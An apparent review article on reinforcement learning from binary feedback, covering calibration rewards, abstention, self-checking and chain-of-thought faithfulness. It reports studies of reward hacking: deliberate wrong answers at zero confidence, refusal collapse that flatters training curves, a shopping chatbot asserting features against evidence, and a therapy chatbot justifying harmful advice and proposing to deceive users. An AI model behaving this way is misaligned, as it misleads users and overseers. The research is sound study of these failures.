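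Penalties can also teach a model to refuse questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analyse a simplified model that answers with probability $P=\sigma(v)$. If answering a question gains $m$ points on average, training changes $v$ in proportion to

$$P(1-P)\,\big[\,m-\beta(v-v_0)\,\big]$$

where $v_0$ is the value of $v$ before training and $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. The factor $P(1-P)$ applies to both the reward and the penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the drift penalty is weakest when the model most needs pulling back.

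If each question had its own $v$, the model would learn which questions to answer. But many questions share parameters, so when most answers lose points, training lowers $v$ for all of these questions, including those the model could answer correctly. The average reward still climbs towards zero as refusals replace errors, so the training curve looks like an improvement.

Che and colleagues reproduced this collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which within ten training steps stopped answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, but later started answering again in the only run they did. Their proof doesn't cover ordinary language models, and such a collapse isn't inevitable. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model without documents initially gave more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG, but still answered about a third of the questions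 after training.

GRPO's division causes a further problem once answers become rare. If only one of eight responses gives an answer, that response gets 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty. The threshold therefore moves to 50%. If the penalty was set at 4.5, for a threshold of 82%, training now also rewards answering when the chance of being right is between 50% and 82%, where answering loses points on average.

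### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer and state its confidence. The user, or a program, can then hide answers below a chosen confidence level. This works only if training rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

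$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It penalises confident errors most. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a wrong answer scores −0.81 and a right one 0.99, compared with −0.25 and 0.75 at a confidence of 0.5.

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

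The last term is zero only when $q=p$, so the best report is the true probability. At a 60% chance of being right, reporting 0.6 scores 0.36 on average, and reporting 1 scores only 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. A scoring rule is called proper if honest reporting gives the best average score.

An honest report earns $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. This would fail without the correctness term, because a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it produced empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

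Another proper scoring rule, the log loss, has the same weakness even with the correctness term. It replaces $(q-y)^2$ with $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, and an honest report then earns

$$p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.07, while a deliberate error with zero confidence scores exactly 0. The honest attempt scores better only above about a 65% chance of being right. Raising the reward for right answers from 1 to 5 lowers that threshold to about 2%, but no finite reward removes it, because the log loss has no upper limit.

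Damani and colleagues showed the problem in a small guessing game. A model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the log loss, it nearly always did this, so it was perfectly calibrated but got no answers right. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

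### How RLCR performed

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. For training, Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. A program checked whether each answer exactly matched the known one. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and science.

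| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| RLCR with log loss | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

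The calibration term barely reduced accuracy, and it made confidence more informative. Given a random right answer and a random wrong answer on HotpotQA, the model trained only on correctness gave the right one higher confidence no more often than chance. The model trained with RLCR did so 69% of the time, and 68% of the time on the unfamiliar questions.

The correctness reward raised calibration error on the unfamiliar questions from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA the error fell, but mainly because more answers were right. The model almost always stated a confidence between 90% and 100%. However, the researchers asked it to state a confidence only after training, so part of RLCR's advantage comes from having practised this.

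An average error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large, and models trained with RLCR sometimes gave high confidence to two contradictory answers to the same question. Gains were also smaller with the newer Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.36 after ordinary training and 0.23 after RLCR. The log loss performed slightly worse than the Brier score but didn't cause the collapse seen in the guessing game, so a flawed incentive doesn't always lead to bad behaviour.

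He and colleagues compared RLCR with their own method by counting RLCR's answers as abstentions whenever its stated confidence was below a threshold $t$. They gave $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, then averaged the scores over thresholds. RLCR scored higher than their method with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 to 0.214) but lower with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.236 to 0.261). RLCR's confidences came only in steps of 0.1, which limits how finely a user can set the threshold.

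*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to several answers at once, each with its own confidence. Given a patient's symptoms, the model might answer tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. On medical cases that can have more than one acceptable diagnosis, the model's three answers included an average of 0.77 acceptable diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But its first answer was right less often, 43% of the time instead of 55%. On programming tasks, the accuracy of the first answer rose from 27% to 48%.

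### Which confidence rewards can a model exploit?

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards of this kind make deliberate errors pay. They consider any pair of functions, $f(q)$ for right answers and $g(q)$ for wrong ones. The pair is safe if

$$\frac{f'(q)}{q-1}=\frac{g'(q)}{q}\le 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0)\ge g(0)$$

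where $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the values as $q$ approaches 0. The equation makes honest confidence optimal. The other conditions ensure that a more likely answer never earns less than a less likely one.

RLCR only just meets these conditions. If a developer doubled the weight of the squared error to improve calibration, an honest report would score $2p^2-p$, which is negative when the chance of being right is below 50%. On such hard questions, the model would then score higher by giving an answer it gave no chance of being right. Tan and colleagues also found this selective cheating with unsafe rewards on ordinary datasets. An ordinary correctness reward is technically safe, since it never favours a wrong answer, but it gives the same reward whatever confidence the model states.

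They also show that RLCR and the penalty of Kalai and colleagues belong to the same family. Stating a confidence of 0.6 is like agreeing to answer at every threshold up to 0.6 and to abstain at every threshold above it. Adding up the rewards over these thresholds, with a weight of $2(1-t)$ on each, gives

$$f(q)=\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2,\qquad g(q)=-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-q^2$$

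which is RLCR's reward exactly. Other weights produce other safe rewards. The Brier score treats overstating and understating confidence by the same amount as equally bad, but a developer of a medical tool might prefer a reward that punishes overstatement more. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, such rewards did tend to shift models' confidence in the intended direction.

### Could these methods use thumbs ratings?

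All of these experiments used correctness labels, and most needed questions with short, known answers. Even those answers can be hard to check reliably. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers because checking errors could make training unstable. A single right-or-wrong label or confidence score is a poor fit for a biography with one wrong date among 30 facts.

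If a developer replaced correctness with thumbs votes in RLCR's formula, the model would score best by reporting the probability of approval as its confidence. With the earlier approval rates of 80% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones, a model with a 60% chance of being right should report 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. For an answer with no chance of being right, it should report 0.5. These reports would be well-calibrated predictions of the vote, but they would mislead a user who read them as the chance that the answer was right.

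Showing voters the model's stated confidence could also reward the model for overstating it. The proof that a model scores best on average by reporting its confidence honestly assumes that the report doesn't change the outcome. The 60% in "Mount Kenya, 60% sure" doesn't affect whether the answer is right, but it may make a user less willing to approve the answer. A developer could keep the number from affecting the vote by hiding it until afterwards, though hedges in the text would still have an effect.

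A bonus for abstentions is harder to set than it looks, because the right size depends on how often users approve of right and wrong answers on each topic. The developer would have to check a sample of the answers to learn these rates. If users approve of 0.8 of right answers, 0.5 of wrong answers and 0.3 of abstentions, a bonus of 0.425 would raise the threshold from below zero to 75%. But on topics where users catch errors and $b$, the approval rate for wrong answers, is 0.1, the same bonus would produce a threshold of 89%.

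Some researchers have used confidence in training on judgements. According to Damani and colleagues, Leng and colleagues (2025) included stated confidence when training reward models, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model according to how confident a listener seemed to become in its answers. No one appears to have published a test of a proper scoring rule on users' thumbs ratings.

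It may be more practical to teach a model how confident to be using questions with known answers, and to use votes only for tone and style. The results on unfamiliar questions suggest that some of the caution would carry over to other topics. But if users gave fewer thumbs-up to hesitant answers, training on those votes would tend to reduce that caution. None of these experiments trained a model on both signals.

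## Does binary feedback make a model reason about whether it is right?

RLCR rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately, so the model has to produce some estimate of whether it is right. Ordinary votes and correctness rewards don't require one. Even so, models trained on right-or-wrong rewards often write "Wait, let me check that" before they answer, which looks like reasoning about correctness.

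A model that drafts "Mount Meru", compares the mountain's height with Mount Kenya's, and changes its answer has carried out a check. A model might instead say "I'm not sure" because it has an internal estimate that "Mount Meru" is probably wrong. The third claim is that the text a model writes before its answer, often called its chain of thought, reflects what produced the answer. A model could satisfy one claim and fail the others. For example, it could settle on Mount Kenya at once and then write a comparison of heights that played no part in the choice.

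| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The model carries out checks that change its answer | Adding or removing the checks changes how often it is right | More words such as "wait" |
| An internal estimate of being right governs what it says | Its claims change when the estimate changes | Researchers can read an estimate from the model's internal numbers |
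| Its written reasoning reflects what produced the answer | Cutting or altering the reasoning changes the answer | The reasoning is clear and plausible |

### Longer reasoning in DeepSeek-R1

The best-known evidence that models learn to check their answers comes from training with a correctness reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a pretrained model, without example solutions. The model wrote 16 responses to each question in mathematics, programming or logic. A program rewarded correct final answers and gave a second reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

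On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek counted how often the model used ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many uses at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early on and became common only after about step 8,000.

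This count is weak evidence of checking. Longer responses contain more of most words, and the list includes "but" and "however", which have many other uses. The surge in "wait" also came around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length.

The published excerpt of DeepSeek's best-known example doesn't show the model finding a mistake either. Partway through an algebra problem, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again. It then repeats its original first step, which was correct.

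The large gain in accuracy is better evidence that the longer reasoning was useful, but the gain was much smaller on questions about obscure facts. On SimpleQA, a set of such questions, DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 30.3%, compared with 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3, a chatbot built from the same pretrained model. A model can check a sum by doing it another way, but if it has learned the wrong height for Mount Meru, thinking for longer gives it nothing to check the height against.

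### Do the checks change the answer?

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this by intervening while a model wrote. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model, with a copy they trained on a correctness reward. Training raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained copy wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the original.

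One problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers $x$ and $y$ between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$$

In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the task is to count the pairs $(x,y)$ that solve an equation. The left-hand side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, so a pair is a solution if either factor is zero. The first factor gives 67 pairs and the second gives 51, but both lists contain $(0,0)$, so the right answer is 117. The original model misses the overlap, while the trained copy checks for it and answers correctly.

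To see how much such choices matter in general, the researchers ran the original model and the trained copy together as they generated a single text. When the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained copy's token, and otherwise they used the original model's. The trained copy supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

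Some of this gain came from how the response began. The trained copy always opened with "Alright", and forcing the original model to start with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The copy's later choices added another 5.2 percentage points. In a sample of successful responses, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Only 2.6% were opening words, pauses such as "Wait", or the prefix "Re", as in "Recheck".

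Adding "Wait" by a fixed rule made the original model worse. Forcing the word at points where the two models often differed lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Another rule forced "Wait" whenever it was among the five likeliest tokens, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained copy used the word almost that often without being forced to.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may have made the model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong. This fits their finding that the same word helped or hurt depending on where it appeared. Their experiment shows that a few well-placed decisions change the answer, and that some of those decisions are checks. But they didn't test the replacements that introduced a check separately from the rest, so the gain could also come from better choices about how to set up a problem.

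### New abilities or easier access to old ones?

A pretrained model may already be able to check its work but rarely do so. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" for training that makes a model do more reliably what it can already do, and "creation" for training that expands what it can do. Either kind of training can raise a model's score.

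Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether training on correctness rewards teaches models new reasoning by giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models beat the models they started from when each had one attempt, but the original models caught up and then solved more problems when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The original models' successful solutions to hard problems also included long, reflective reasoning. The researchers conclude that this training makes good solutions more frequent but doesn't produce new kinds of reasoning.

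A model with hundreds of attempts can also be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem 23% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes counting an attempt only if its reasoning is correct too, and argues that, by this measure, rewarding correct answers does promote correct reasoning.

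Yue and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. On GSM8K, they took problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The original model had at least one soundly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six. Luck therefore doesn't explain most of the original models' successes in this small sample. However, one sound solution among many attempts is weak evidence of how often each model reasons soundly, which is what matters to someone who sees a single answer.

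Results from 2026 mostly support the view that training draws out abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The model from before this training solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the gain from training came from better formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

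Very small prompts can have a similar effect to training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), fixing the first two tokens of a pretrained model's response brought its performance close to that of a version trained with reinforcement learning. The wording of such cues is arbitrary. When the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, "Think duck duck goose" became about as good as the original phrase at prompting a model to reason. DeepSeek-R1-Zero may have benefited from similar training data, since *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the model's pretraining data included a good deal of written reasoning, some of it probably generated by other models.

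Even random rewards can raise some test scores. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a mathematical Qwen model on 100 mathematics prompts with rewards unrelated to its answers, and its scores on mathematics tests rose. The same training cut another model, OLMo 3, from 86% accuracy on GSM8K to about 32%. Random rewards seem to make a model's most likely responses more likely, which helps only if those responses were already good. A rising score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything from the verdicts on its answers.

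There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can create new abilities. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments in which a model had learned separate skills but had never seen them combined, and reinforcement learning taught it combinations that carried over to new tasks. The paper concludes that whether training creates an ability depends on what the model could do beforehand. A model that can already multiply and compare numbers might learn from correctness rewards to multiply, compare and then revise, even if it had almost never done all three in a row. A check that the model now makes regularly is useful to a user whether or not the model could make it once in a hundred attempts before training.

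### Internal estimates of being right

A model can have some information about its own accuracy without binary feedback. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose answers and then judge whether each one was true. Large models gave fairly well-calibrated probabilities when the question had a suitable format. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small classifier on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and the classifier could usually distinguish true statements from false ones.

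This second method, called probing, shows that the information is present, but a classifier could pick up a pattern that the model never uses. Researchers need separate evidence that what the model says depends on its estimate.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured this dependence before and after training on approval. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of "bullshit" for speech indifferent to truth. They tested the shopping chatbots they had earlier trained on immediate satisfaction. The feedback came from simulated customers and recorded approval rather than correctness, though not as a simple thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

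In each test, a user wanted a product with a certain feature. The chatbot's prompt indicated that the cheapest product had the feature, indicated that it lacked the feature, or gave no information either way. A second language model then classified what the chatbot told the user. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Information in the prompt | Said the product had the feature: before training | After | Expressed uncertainty: before training | After |
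|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

The trained chatbot usually claimed that the product had the feature, whatever the prompt said. One explanation would be that training had damaged its ability to read the product information. To find out, Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about the same feature and took the probability it gave to each option as its internal belief $p$. They compared this with its claim to the user, $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and defined a Bullshit Index:

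$$\text{BI}=1-|\,\mathrm{corr}(p,y)\,|$$

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it tells users the first two are true and the others false, the correlation between its probabilities and its claims is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the third is true, the correlation falls to 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also have an index of 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. Researchers must check the sign of the correlation to tell honesty from consistent lying.

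After training on approval, the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that training weakened the model's tendency to report the truth but did not make it much worse at identifying it. This is the clearest evidence that training on approval can weaken the link between a model's internal estimate and its output.

The test is still limited. The "belief" is the model's answer to a differently worded question, and training may affect answers to the two kinds of question differently. The facts were also in the prompt, so the model only had to read them. For Mount Meru, the model's estimate may be wrong, and reporting it faithfully would then be an honest error.

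Training can also strengthen the link, as RLCR and TruthRL did with the help of an answer key.

### Does the written reasoning reflect what produced the answer?

A correct answer after a page of reasoning gives the impression that the reasoning led to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting the reasoning short. After each token of the reasoning, they made the model answer at once and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had originally given. They then averaged the difference between these probabilities and the final one, $p_T$:

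$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning, $T$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the answer's probability is 0.95 throughout the reasoning, the score is zero. If it is 0.1 for the first half and 0.95 for the second, the score is about 0.22 with natural logarithms.

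A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is complete enough for someone else to follow. The researchers removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to a second language model, once with the original question and once without. If the second model reached the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, using a program that scored only the final answer. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points.

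The researchers also trained the model to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks with low scores for both measures, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, with an average difference in accuracy of 5 points. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an advantage of 18 points. Correctness rewards therefore seem to produce reasoning that helps when the task requires it. On tasks that the model can solve without written reasoning, the text before the answer may have little effect on the answer, even if it contains the word "check".

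These problems have remedies, but each uses more information than a single bit. On eight of the worst tasks, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 64 explanations by a stronger model, with the final answers removed. Causal importance then reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without this step. Adding either measure to the reward also made the reasoning more important and easier to follow, while accuracy stayed about the same.

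### Justifying what raters had rewarded

Williams and colleagues examined the written reasoning of one of their therapy chatbots after training it on approval from simulated users, 10% of whom rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. After training, they gave the model a hidden scratchpad, where it could reason without the user seeing, and compared its reasoning about users whose descriptions differed only in character traits.

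When the model had a chance to think in a scratchpad, it almost never noticed that encouraging drug use was harmful, though it might have if it had been acting out of habit. It usually argued that the harmful reply was good for the user, sometimes misreading the user's situation to reach that conclusion. In many cases it also proposed manipulating or deceiving users for their own supposed benefit. It rarely stated a harmful motive openly.

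The model wrote no such reasoning during training, so the votes can't have rewarded these justifications directly. Williams and colleagues call the result "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. They suggest that the model may have reused in the scratchpad the justifications it had learned to give users.

This evidence is qualitative, since the researchers described examples without reporting how often each kind of justification appeared. They also caution that the scratchpad may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply, so a passage that describes scheming doesn't prove that the model schemed. But the finding counts against the common hope that a model that has learned a bad habit from votes will correct it if it reasons first. *Machine Bullshit* also reports that when GPT-4o-mini was told to reason before answering,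 empty rhetoric became more common by about 21 percentage points, and true but misleading statements by about 12.

### Rewarding the answer or each step

Outcome feedback applies only to the final answer, while process feedback applies to each step of the reasoning. A thumbs-up on a whole reply is usually closer to outcome feedback, since users rarely check the steps.

An invented example shows what outcome feedback can and can't do for reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts and gets 90% of those right. The other 70% contain a reasoning mistake, but 20% of those still reach the right answer.

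| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 27% | 3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 14% | 56% |

If training eliminated every wrong response and kept the right ones in their old proportions, the share of responses with sound reasoning would rise from 30% to 66%. Rewarding correct answers can therefore improve reasoning even if nobody checks the reasoning itself. But 34% of the right answers would still come from faulty reasoning, because a lucky answer earns the same reward as a well-reasoned one.

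In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured how often models reached right answers to school mathematics problems through faulty reasoning. Feedback on final answers (outcome feedback) and feedback on reasoning steps (process feedback) led to similar numbers of wrong final answers. But to get the steps right as well, they needed process feedback or a reward model that imitated it. The share of solutions with right final answers that contained a reasoning error fell from 14.0% in the best earlier system to 3.4% in theirs.

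Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two kinds of feedback on harder problems in 2023. They trained a reward model on about 800,000 individual steps labelled by people, then used it to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. Its pick was correct for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. This shows that step labels help to identify good solutions, but the team did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions.

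Clay and colleagues did train the writer, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the problem about pairs of whole numbers described above. Before training, it solved the problem in about 4% of attempts. Rewarding the right final answer raised this only to 10%. The researchers then had a second language model give partial credit for each of five necessary parts of the solution, and the success rate rose to 92%.

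When each attempt gets only one bit of feedback, a response that factors the equation and counts both lists but doesn't account for the overlap gets the same zero as one that makes no progress. Partial credit reinforces the correct steps, so the model only has to learn the last one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the same lack of signal as a general obstacle on problems a model can't yet solve.

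Clay and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same problem. They show that feedback on steps can lead a model to a solution it rarely finds, but not that the model learns to check its work on other problems. The partial credit also required a known solution, and it can reward reasoning that never reaches the answer. When they started from a copy of the model that they had deliberately trained away from the right answer, its average reward rose to about 0.6 while its success rate stayed at zero.

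DeepSeek chose outcome rewards for reasoning because, in its experience, a model can exploit a learned reward model during long training, whether that reward model scores steps or whole answers. Process feedback from users would also have a problem, because someone who can't tell whether Mount Meru is the right answer probably can't judge the reasoning behind it either. They may approve a well-written false step just as they do a well-written false answer.

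### Does a model trained on votes learn only to avoid disapproval?

Some people argue that a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down learns only how to avoid a bad rating, and nothing about truth. They have a good case, because votes favour a true reply over a false one only if raters approve of the true one more often.

Experiments in which truth and approval conflict support this. The shopping chatbot, the booking assistant and the models trained by Wen and colleagues all won more approval without becoming more accurate. The scratchpad results also show that when such a model reasons, it may argue for whatever the raters rewarded.

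Binary feedback teaches a model more than how to avoid disapproval, because thumbs-up responses also show it what to do. More importantly, being right is often the easiest way to avoid disapproval. Programmers who run a model's code will reject it if it fails, so their votes reward whatever makes the code work, including checks. Even the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correcting the user on most prompts.

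The claim also rests on confusing what training rewards with what a model contains. A chatbot receives no votes while it is writing, and it can learn from past votes without representing disapproval. The multiple-choice test of the shopping chatbot suggests that a model mostly keeps its knowledge from pretraining. Votes change how and when the model uses that knowledge. They can teach it to say either what it has grounds to believe or something more pleasing, depending on what the raters can see.

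### How much carries over from correctness rewards

The best evidence that binary feedback leads to checking comes from answer keys and tests. How far it applies to votes depends on how much more often users approve of right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a model is right with probability $s$ if it checks its work and $u$ if it doesn't. If users approve of right answers at a rate $a$ and of wrong ones at a rate $b$, and see no other difference, checking raises the average approval by

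$$\big[sa+(1-s)b\big]-\big[ua+(1-u)b\big]=(s-u)(a-b)$$

For a correctness reward, $a-b$ is 1, so the expected reward rises by the full gain in accuracy. With votes, that gain is multiplied by the gap in approval, $a-b$, which makes the increase smaller. The table assumes a model that is right 80% of the time with checking and 50% without, and its approval rates are invented.

| | Right ($a$) | Wrong ($b$) | Reward gained by checking |
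|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 1 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Users who catch most errors | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.21 |
| Users who can hardly tell | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.03 |
| Users who prefer agreement with a false belief | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.015 |

In the third row, checking still gets better votes, but its advantage is a tenth as large as with an answer key. Because single votes are noisy, training would need roughly a hundred times as many to detect the advantage as reliably. In the last row, a check that corrects the user's mistake lowers approval. A check that ends in doubt can also lower it, if users prefer a confident wrong answer to "I am not sure".

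*DeepSeek-R1* describes training on general requests without a checkable answer, using a reward model trained on another language model's preferences between pairs of responses. When this training ran too long, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell, so DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. These preferences came from a model, but like thumbs votes they judged quality without an answer key, and training on them did not maintain the problem-solving ability that the model had gained from correctness rewards.

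A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, one on users' votes and the other on an answer key. Researchers could then cut each copy's reasoning short, insert errors and see which copy detects them. None of these studies made that comparison. Until one does, the gains in self-checking from mathematics and programming are a reasonable guide to the effect of votes when users test the answers they receive, but a poor guide for questions like the one about Africa's mountains.

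## How often are models confidently wrong, and how much is feedback to blame?

The leading models of late 2026 still answer a noticeable share of hard factual questions wrongly when they could have declined to answer. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't show this, because it counts a wrong answer and an "I don't know" the same way. The most up-to-date test that counts them separately is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models have to answer questions from memory on subjects such as law, health and software engineering.

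Artificial Analysis grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so declining costs nothing. It also reports a hallucination rate, which covers only the questions that a model didn't get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

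Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The 12-point difference implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which leaves 9% for partial answers and abstentions. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. They answer at most about 4% of all questions incorrectly, a third of Fable 5.2's share. But a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the next lowest rate, at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

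These figures include every wrong answer, whether it starts with "certainly" or "possibly", so they set an upper limit on confident errors. OpenAI's SimpleQA uses similar grades but also measures confidence in two ways. It asks models to state their confidence as a percentage, and it repeats each question 100 times to compare how often a model gives its most common answer with how often that answer is right.

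### More accurate and more often wrong

One model can know more than another and still make more errors. Earlier in 2026, on the first version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, with a net score of 20. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a higher net score, 33, with a slightly lower accuracy, which Artificial Analysis gives as 55%. The other columns can be calculated from these numbers, to within a point or two.

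| | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | 49% |

Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 gave 17 more full answers than Gemini. Two more were right and 15 more were wrong.

Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. If each error loses $\lambda$ points, GPT-5.5 scores $57-37\lambda$ and Gemini scores $55-22\lambda$. The scores are equal at $\lambda=2/15$, or about 0.13, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 12%. GPT-5.5 is the better choice only for someone who wants an answer even when it has less than about a 12% chance of being right. That might be true in a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, but in few other situations.

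OpenAI published more extreme results on SimpleQA in 2025, alongside the paper by Kalai and colleagues. Its o4-mini model was right on 24% of the questions and wrong on 75%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% and wrong on only 26%, because it declined to answer the rest.

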